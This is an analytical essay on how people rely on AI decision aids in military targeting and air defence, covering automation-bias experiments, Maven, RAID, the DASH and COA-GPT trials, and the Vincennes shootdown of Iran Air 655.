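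The aid did not make participants faster at their first decision after an interruption, and 88 percent said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the aid was unobtrusive, but it also makes it less clear how the aid helped.

Neither experiment shows much about what happens when a system is wrong, and an operator who accepted everything on the screen could have done well in both. Bladon and colleagues give no separate results for cases in which the network gave bad advice, and the gaze-based aid pointed only to changes that had occurred.

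### When the advice is wrong

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

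Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. For advice from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to 25 percent for those with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

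That explanation is plausible, but the curve measures reliance on the advice rather than error, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing should usually defer to an adviser with "extensive testing and training". About half of the advice was wrong, but participants had little chance of discovering this.

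In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
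| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the description was favourable and 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, although the adjusted estimate allows for practice scores.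 They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Cadets probably rejected correct advice much less often than the last row of the table suggests. This casts doubt on Kahn and colleagues' reading of the row as strong evidence that people distrust good advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and changed nothing would then count as having rejected it. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because a cadet counts as following it only after changing a correct answer.

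In an Australian experiment described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached or walked past, carrying something such as a rifle, a camera or a phone. The cadets had orders to shoot only after "positive identification of hostile intent". Some clips had labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect.

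Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. This is encouraging, but it applies to things people can see, such as a camera the software has labelled "rifle". Participants could also check the aircraft pictures by eye, at least in the easier rounds. Both experiments therefore test whether people will believe a machine over their own eyes, and it seems that military cadets seldom do. Sight is of little use for checking an estimate of intent.

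In the largest experiment with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of a targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports, as the main result, that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias.

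Shereshevsky uses the result to criticise legal and ethical scholars who assume that people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny. The result counts against that assumption, particularly for strikes likely to kill civilians. But the experiment compares two sources of advice, and a reviewer can trust both too much. Suppose officers approve 80 percent of an analyst's recommendations and 70 percent of a machine's, when only half of each are sound. They would be more sceptical of the machine and still approve far too many of its targets. An experiment has to include recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong to measure automation bias directly.

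The reviewer may matter as much as the machine. Approval rates were higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's summary of the results posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), although none of these traits makes a target more likely to be lawful.

### What officers say about trust

Asking officers whether they trust AI is much easier than testing what they do with it. The West Point cadets were both enthusiastic and wary. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was 88 points among cadets and 73 among the public. But net agreement that AI is more accurate than people was minus 7 among cadets and plus 27 among the public.

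More senior people also seem wary. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that American service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust was influenced by the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it. The survey described imaginary systems and varied nine of their features, so that changes in trust could be traced to particular features. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a similar method with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to study trust in AI for strategic decisions, which are further from the operations room.

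Such surveys can help predict whether officers will welcome a new system, but they are a weaker guide to whether officers will catch its errors. In the adjusted comparison of cadets and the public, neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge of AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, so a navy that chose reviewers for their stated scepticism might not get better reviews.

### Numbers, words and evidence lists

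A display can show the same estimate as "79 percent", "high", a coloured bar or a list of reasons. The air defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted disliked numbers. They thought of threat as a fuzzy concept and said that a number implies more precision than the assessment has. The words "high", "medium" and "low" were enough for them. Liebhaber and Feher therefore proposed a display in which the algorithm calculates a rating from 1 to 7, but the officer sees one of these words and a graph of how the rating has changed.

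The officers have a point, because the warship's 79 percent depends on an estimated base rate of 1 in 20. If the true rate could be anything from 1 in 40 to 1 in 10, the same evidence gives a probability anywhere from 65 to 89 percent, so the second digit of "79" means very little.

People interpret words for probability differently without noticing. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, gave the best-known example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. On a warship, if a system rates the probability of hostile intent as "high", and the programmer meant 60 percent but the captain reads it as 95 percent, the captain could shoot down an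 airliner by mistake.

Words such as "high" also leave out information an officer needs for a decision. If "high" covers everything above 67 percent, a commander with a threshold of 90 percent can't tell whether the estimate for an aircraft has passed it. The officers are really objecting to false precision, which a range would avoid while still giving numbers. A range of 65 to 89 percent shows the uncertainty, and because all of it is below 90 percent, this commander would know not to fire yet.

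Liebhaber and Feher cite studies in which graphics reduced bias and suited comparative judgements, such as which of two aircraft is more threatening. Another study they cite found that graphics made people less inclined to take risks. It is unclear how this would affect decisions on the ship, where firing risks killing passengers and holding fire risks losing the crew. Liebhaber and Feher also cite work by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggesting that people reason better with counts than with percentages. A display could show, for example, that 72 of 91 aircraft that behaved like this one were hostile, but it should do so only if the figures come from an actual count.

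Evidence lists let the officer check the basis for a threat rating. In Liebhaber and Feher's design, the raw data for each cue, such as a speed of 230 knots, appear in the middle of a panel. Bars on opposite sides show how much each cue raised or lowered the threat rating. This improves on the SABER window, which listed only supporting evidence. The cues are listed from most to least important. This order may itself influence the reader, since studies of Navy and Army air defence officers found that the order of information affected their judgement. Liebhaber and Feher presented the design as a proposal that still needed testing with users.

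The bars also can't reveal every error. They show how heavily the software weighted a cue, but not whether that weight was justified. If two cues had the same cause, both would still get long bars.

*Black Box Warfare* tested a simpler kind of explanation. When participants saw more detailed information behind each recommendation, their preference for human analysts disappeared. According to the paper, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. That may be true, but people would also approve more recommendations if the explanations just made the system more persuasive. These two effects are easy to tell apart if some recommendations are wrong, because explanations that help people think should lower approval of the wrong recommendations and raise approval of the correct ones.

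### Fatigue, fear and rank

None of the experiments tested how a tired officer responds to a wrong rating at the end of a watch at sea. The cadets at West Point finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, while a watch lasts for hours and almost every aircraft that appears during it is harmless. Liebhaber and Feher describe an operations room with more than 20 consoles and up to eight types of display, where staff copy critical data onto a whiteboard by hand while they listen to radio messages and write reports.

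Short experiments also have unrealistic error rates. In the aircraft task, about half of the advice was bad, and a navy would be unlikely to buy a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a thousand correct ratings has good reason to trust the next one, and so may be less prepared for a rare mistake than a cadet in a 12-minute test. The experiments also missed errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the system raises no alert, and the aircraft task could not detect them.

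Fear is harder still to reproduce. Participants in these studies did not risk dying if they held fire or killing someone if they fired. Horowitz and Kahn made some rounds harder by giving participants less time and hiding more of the aircraft, and participants took AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds. That may hint at the effect of pressure, but it is also sensible to rely more on an adviser when the picture is worse. Real danger could make an officer cling to the machine's answer or fire on a hunch regardless of it, and we can't tell which from these laboratory experiments.

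The effect of rank could be studied more easily. In the aircraft task, the advice came from a "team member", and participants could ignore it without penalty. On a ship, a junior officer who doubts a rating may have to contradict a captain who has already accepted it. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with whole teams to test a related possibility, that standing procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Such an experiment could give one junior member the evidence that the software is wrong, have the senior officer endorse the software's rating, and record how often the junior member's doubt reaches the person who gives the order.

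## Systems in service and proposed, in programme records and exercises

The aids in those experiments were mostly prototypes and replicas. The systems that armed forces now use or are trying out mainly find objects and choose weapons to use against them, which are different tasks from estimating intent. RAID, an American research programme that ended in 2008, was one of the best-documented attempts to predict an enemy's intentions.

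### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explains in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that people who watched screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir then built the platform now called the Maven Smart System.

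The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes Maven's functions, based partly on Palantir's demonstrations. The platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images detect and classify objects. Yellow boxes on the display mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that must not be struck. The "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes an aircraft or other weapons platform and a munition for each target.

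In March 2026, Stanley demonstrated how these functions fit together. With a few clicks, a user turns an object on the map into a "detection" and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including what to strike the target with. The user selects one and can start carrying it out in the same system.

These functions identify an object, locate it and determine what could hit it. A yellow box around a truck means that the truck looks like things the algorithm learned to mark. None of these accounts describes a function that estimates what the driver intends. An army fighting another army may not need such a function, because its orders usually allow it to strike an enemy tank whatever the crew is planning. But whether a pickup truck is a threat depends almost entirely on who is in it and what they intend, which a person has to work out.

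The accounts don't mention a probability on the display either. Object detectors normally calculate a confidence score for each box and show only boxes that score above a threshold. If Maven works this way, a user who sees two yellow boxes can't tell whether one of them barely passed the threshold.

The system also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, according to Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project (interviewed in Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. These figures don't show what the models did with each target, which matters because summarising ten reports about a building is a much safer job for a language model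 than deciding that the building is a target.

The published rates are also hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said at a Palantir event that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That would be 24,000 a day, nearly five times Manson's higher figure. Whitworth and Manson may be counting different things, and neither figure measures accuracy.

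Rates like these leave little time for review. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly uses about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nobody has said the corps works at that pace. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, though it fits the laboratory finding that people check reliable aids less carefully.

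Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The targeter was selecting and approving targets, so Palantir's statement can be true even when the human review is not a meaningful check.

### Maven's growth

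In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. The order also moved oversight from the geospatial agency to Stanley's office. All US combatant commands already used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. NATO acquired its own version in March 2025.

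Emelia Probasco, a CSET researcher and former naval officer, says in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven lacked formal training because it was not yet a program of record. She also thinks this loose structure helped Maven grow so quickly.

Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Using one display instead of eight saves a great deal of time. But an officer with separate systems might notice that two of them give conflicting reports about a vehicle. If Maven merges those reports before anyone sees them, the officer may not learn of the conflict unless the software flags it.

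A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it matters whether Maven remains a tool for sharing information or becomes a platform for command and control. Maven now proposes targets and passes them to people for review. As a command platform, the official said, it could in theory start doing the targeting itself. The Pentagon would not say whether Maven will become the centre of its plan to connect all its sensors and weapons. The official also called Stanley's demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not show everything the platform does, so the public description of Maven may be both flattering and incomplete.

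### RAID: a program that predicted the enemy

From 2004 to 2008, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme to develop software that would estimate intent directly. The software was meant for infantry officers fighting insurgents in a city. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes it and its first tests.

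RAID took in a three-dimensional map that included doors and windows, data on each side's weapons, the commander's priorities, and reports of where both forces were. One part used a Bayesian network to link each enemy team's actions to its likely emotions and goals. Another searched through possible moves and countermoves, much as a chess program does, and a third looked for deception. Within five minutes, RAID produced a forecast of the next half hour, including the enemy's most likely course and the most dangerous one, each with a likelihood.

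RAID also recommended moves for the commander's own troops. The recommendations were a by-product of its predictions, because it could not forecast the enemy's reactions without assuming what those troops would do.

DARPA tested RAID in simulated battles against five experienced wargamers, who played the insurgents and chose their own tactics. Each commander fought the same battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experts. The order varied, and the wargamers could not tell which kind of help the commander had.

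Commanders did better with RAID than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of battles. If the two were equally good, RAID would do at least that well about 24 percent of the time. In the second of the two experiments, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, and the reported statistical significance of the difference was 81 percent, below the usual standard of 95. These results suggest that RAID was roughly as useful as the staff of four experts, though they don't show that it was better. That would still be valuable to a company commander, who normally has no such staff in battle.

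There is less evidence on intent. The insurgents attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff identified three. These counts leave out false alerts.

RAID also recognised the emotional state of enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one battle it labelled a team on the flank "cowardly", the commander decided not to reinforce that flank, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had told certain teams which emotions to act out, so the test shows that RAID could recognise cowardice acted out by a wargamer. A real fighter who hangs back may be frightened or may be waiting for the flank to be left open.

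Two other conditions made the test easier than a battle. Both sides knew the exact position and strength of every unit. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations. This ensured that the scores reflected RAID's advice, but it also meant that nobody could find out whether a commander would have caught its mistakes.

In later experiments, the commander started with information on only 20 to 25 percent of the insurgents. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report how well RAID estimated the insurgents' current positions. They measured error as the radius that circles around the estimated positions would need to contain half of the actual ones.

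| Error in estimated positions | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of estimates had an error no larger than | 76 metres | 115 metres |
| Share of estimates with an error of 50 metres or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

This result favours RAID more clearly than the battle scores do, but it concerns the enemy's location, not its intent. The measure also excludes the half of the enemy that was hardest to find, so software could score well while missing a team waiting in ambush.

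Kott and Milks defend comparing RAID with people instead of setting a fixed standard of accuracy. The accuracy of any estimate depends on the quality of the sensors and the cunning of the enemy, so the same software could look excellent against one opponent and useless against another. Comparing it with experts who have the same information largely removes this problem. The comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to buy the software, but it is less useful to a commander deciding whether to act on a particular forecast, because software can be more accurate than a human staff and still be wrong most of the time.

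Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, write that the staff did worse because they often applied a pattern they had learned earlier and then discounted evidence against it, as the air defence officers did with their first template. This led to gross errors against an inventive opponent. The staff's estimates were also usually worse in battles where they conferred more. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring used up attention, but difficult battles would probably also give a staff more to discuss.

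The US Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles, where a company commander used it on the move to estimate likely ambushes and escape routes. Kott and Milks cite reports that the Army was incorporating it into its intelligence and command systems. According to the draft Wikipedia article *Real time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision making (RAID)*, American defence agencies had funded 18 projects using part of RAID's technology by 2021.

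### Deep Green: a graph of possible futures

DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was meant to help commanders think further ahead. According to USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008), it would generate options for every side in an operation and predict how likely each of many futures was. It would also infer the commander's intent, not the enemy's, from hand-drawn sketches and spoken words.

One design, which Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues developed for the contractor SAIC, built a branching graph of simulated futures. A component called Crystal Ball would compare the graph with reports from the real operation, update the likelihood of each branch and delete some branches. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* explains that it would then show where the commander needed more options or would soon have to decide. The programme's manager told AFCEA, a professional association for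 military communications, that the system would alert the commander if a good future was becoming less likely than a bad one.

Deleting branches is necessary because their number grows so quickly. Suppose the enemy will make four decisions, each with three options that have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. This gives 81 possible futures. Deleting every future with a probability below 1 percent leaves 31. But there is a nearly 14 percent chance that the battle will follow one of the 50 deleted futures, which the commander can no longer see. SAIC's design also spent most of its computing power on the likeliest branches, but an enemy seeking surprise has good reason to choose an unlikely one.

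DARPA acknowledged that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated plans, but it intended to fund research on generating them anyway. The Deep Green programme has since ended. These accounts describe its design but not how often its forecasts came true.

DARPA has since returned to prediction with a programme called Kallisti. In 2025 it asked for proposals for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model how adversaries see their situation and weigh risks and rewards, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. The programme is meant to help national security officials deter adversaries, so its predictions would concern strategy more than individual aircraft or infantry teams.

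### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force's recent experiments are about choosing what to do. In 2025 it ran a series of them called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second, DASH 2, seven development teams had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets somebody has already identified. Henley reports in an official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

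That is about 300 solutions per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them, while human crews took about 16 minutes to come up with their own. The tools therefore ranked their solutions and usually explained the ranking, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). Ranking makes the output usable, but an officer who reads only the top five is relying on the software to rule out the other 295 or so.

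The release says the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. A Space Force general whose team led the experiments was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The general said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but the software's plans weren't necessarily all workable. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud cover.

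An experienced operator could catch that error, because clouds are visible and the limits of infrared sensors are well known. But the operator would have to know which of the plan's many assumptions to check.

DASH 3, in September 2025, compared software with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain on larger problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the main results:

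| | Best software tool | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans judged viable and tactically valid | 97% | 48% |
| Time to produce plans | Under 1 minute, for AI systems generally | About 19 minutes |

The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its project leader, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. All had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand, and they often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool, by contrast, had reworked every spreadsheet and document so that its software could read them.

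The comparison is also between the best of six tools and the operators as a group. If every tool produced valid plans 85 percent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best of the six scores would average about 93 percent through luck alone. Luck cannot explain all of the actual 49-point gap, but the other five scores would better show what a typical tool can do.

It's also unclear whether DASH 3 tested the weakness that the cloud example exposed. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people manually added its effects as airfield closures or delays. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. But a plan that overlooks clouds contains nothing invented, so a search for hallucinations might not catch it.

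The 97 percent figure measures one tool's unaided output, so it does not show whether operators rejected the bad 3 percent. One operator, a lieutenant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. According to Ohlund, none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

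### COA-GPT at Project Convergence

The US Army is testing COA-GPT, a planning system that uses generative AI to propose and compare courses of action. The Army included it in Project Convergence, its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. Officers can draw on a shared map to show the software what they want, much like the sketches in Deep Green. According to the Army's account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, the aim is to shorten planning from days or hours to seconds.

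The account describes COA-GPT as a research testbed and gives no figures for how many of its plans were workable or how they compared with plans made by a human staff. The Army also wants to use it to study how generative AI changes the work of planning staffs and what skills those staffs will need.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, by the Italian army officer Gallitelli (2025), uses COA-GPT as a case study in a critique of machine planning. Gallitelli argues that predictions about an enemy rely on past experience, so they cannot anticipate when the enemy will act unconventionally. One example is Ukraine's fierce resistance to the Russian invasion in 2022. The warning is fair, but human planners also rely on the past, and RAID's staff were worse than the software at abandoning old patterns.

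Gallitelli's history of the Vietnam War may be more relevant. American leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead, so units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Plans per minute is a similarly convenient measure, and developers judged on it will build software that produces many plans.

### How plans depend on the enemy's intent

Planning software starts with a target or a mission and looks for a way to deal with it. It has to consider fuel, range, timing and the available weapons, all of which people can look up or calculate. An intent estimator addresses the earlier question of whether an aircraft is a target at all. Software could be excellent at planning without being able to estimate intent, as seems to be true of the tools in DASH 2, whose task began with an identified target.

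But every plan includes assumptions about the enemy. Planning to intercept an aircraft means assuming that it is hostile, and planning to defend four buildings means making assumptions about which ones the enemy will attack. Suppose a planning tool produces a workable interception plan 97 percent of the time, and the aircraft from the earlier example has a 79 percent probability of being hostile. If the two are independent, the chance that the plan is both workable and aimed at a hostile aircraft is 0.97 × 0.79, or about 77 percent. A judge who checked only whether the plan would work would still score the tool at 97 percent.

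A detailed plan can make its assumptions look more certain than they are. An officer who sees a 79 percent rating is reminded that the aircraft may be harmless. But if the planning software receives only the label "hostile", its plan may show an intercept time, a fuel margin and a 97 percent chance of success without indicating that the label was a guess. Planning software could avoid this by showing the probability next to each plan and including options that are useful if the label is wrong, such as sending a fighter to look at the aircraft.

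### Exercises run by a programme's sponsor

DARPA, the Air Force and the Army each tested systems they were paying for. Such tests can show whether software works outside the laboratory, how fast it is and whether soldiers can use it. They can also reveal specific faults that developers can correct before anyone relies on the system.

They are weaker evidence of how often a system will be right in a war, because the sponsor chooses the problems, the human opponents, the scoring and which results to publish. RAID's testers reduced these biases by matching each battle with an identical one, using opponents who were trying to win and didn't know what they were facing, and publishing a comparison in which the software lost 7 of 18 pairs. DASH 3's published results are less protected against these biases, so the 97 percent is probably best read as a sign of what well-prepared software can do on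 a well-described problem.

None of these exercises measured how often people caught the software's errors. DASH could do so fairly easily by adding some faulty plans to the output, including a few that would work perfectly but target a civilian aircraft. A high approval rate for the faulty plans would embarrass the sponsor, which is a good reason for someone else to run the test.

### How much each system automates

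The table maps the systems to the four stages of automation introduced earlier. It shows the intended design for Deep Green and, for the other systems, the functions that officials, developers or reporters have described.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing information | Selecting a decision | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (in service) | Merges more than 150 data sources | Detects and classifies objects; no documented estimate of intent | Proposes weapons and courses of action | People approve targets; the system helps carry out the chosen action |
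| RAID (2004–2008) | Reads reports of both sides' positions | Estimates hidden positions, goals, feints and next moves, with likelihoods | Recommends friendly moves | Commander gives the orders |
| Deep Green (ended) | Reads data from command systems | Simulates futures and updates their likelihoods | Points out coming decisions and helps generate options | Commander gives the orders |
| DASH 2 tools (experimental) | Receive the problem and available weapons | Receive targets that are already identified | Rank weapons for each target | Outside the experiment |
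| DASH 3 tools (experimental) | Receive a prepared briefing | Calculate risk, fuel, time and routes | Propose multi-step plans | Outside the experiment |
| COA-GPT (research testbed) | Receives instructions and map drawings | No documented estimate of intent | Generates and compares plans | Outside the experiment |

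## Accident inquiries and false warnings

Real engagements make officers fear for their lives, which laboratory experiments can't do. Investigators can sometimes compare what a crew believed during an engagement with what its computers recorded at the time. The most detailed comparison concerns the USS Vincennes, whose captain shot down an airliner in 1988. He had in mind an earlier disaster in which another crew had waited too long.

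### The Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had followed the jet on radar but did not expect it to attack. Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly struck ships that traded with Iran, but its pilots had not attacked American warships. The Stark had a gun that could detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. They had the authority to defend the ship, but they recognised the attack too late to use it.

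American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In effect, this lowered their threshold for firing. Ships also had orders to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an airliner leaving an Iranian airport started out as a suspected enemy, and the crew had to find reasons to change the label.

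### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force, and its route passed close to the ship. The ship's radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, having known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

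The ship's combat system, Aegis, can track many objects at once. Crews can approve each launch or let Aegis engage tracks that fit rules they have switched on in advance. Under the rules in force that day, Aegis sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries once a minute and could raise alerts about approaching aircraft. One of the ship's close-in guns was in automatic mode, but a "hold fire" setting kept it from firing. Only the captain and the tactical action officer could release weapons. Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so it was people who decided that this one was an F-14 fighter.

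They did so because of an IFF reply. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight, but an operator saw a military code that Iranian F-14s had used and announced an F-14. The operator had selected the airliner's track near the runway, but the IFF set did not follow the track automatically and kept listening to the area around the airport for about 90 seconds. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, and that the weather could have carried the signal unusually far. Aegis never attached this reply to the airliner's track.

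By the end, the operations room had a very different picture of the aircraft from the one in the computer:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Civilian code only | Military code used by F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing past 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Veering into an attack |

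Some of these memories formed after the shot. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The false reports of a descent had begun 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, and the investigators could not fully explain them. The officer who made them may have read out the falling range and been misheard, or may have confused range with altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe.

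The aircraft's track number is another possible source of confusion. Aegis first numbered the track 4474, then changed it to 4131 to match another ship's number. About three minutes before the launch, a British ship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. Anyone who looked up 4474 after that would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude, and one operator did select it for five seconds. The report rules out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that would be a different mistake from looking up 4474 after it was reassigned.

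The correct altitude was available on the console in front of Rogers's main adviser on air threats, but the large screen Rogers was watching could not display altitude. The adviser passed on the reports without checking them, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Pentagon faulted the adviser for this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Another officer jumped up and said the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the remark, and the engagement continued.

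The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, is the closest thing to a control group. Two of its operators thought the aircraft was a regular Iranian airline flight, and its captain judged it harmless. The Sides was not in the gun battle, so its crew were under less pressure. The operators recalled telling their tactical action officer what they thought, but the officer did not remember hearing it, and the timeline shows no message to the Vincennes about either judgement.

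The investigators listed 16 grounds for Rogers's decision, including the memory of the Stark. Several of them hardly distinguish an attacker from an airliner. For example, the aircraft did not answer nine radio warnings, but five of these went out on a military frequency. A briefing had told crews that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on it, so silence there was about equally likely from either. The base rate also favoured an airliner. Civilian flights had six scheduled departure times from Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there in the previous week. But Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April, so the gunboat fight was a reason to think an attack more likely.

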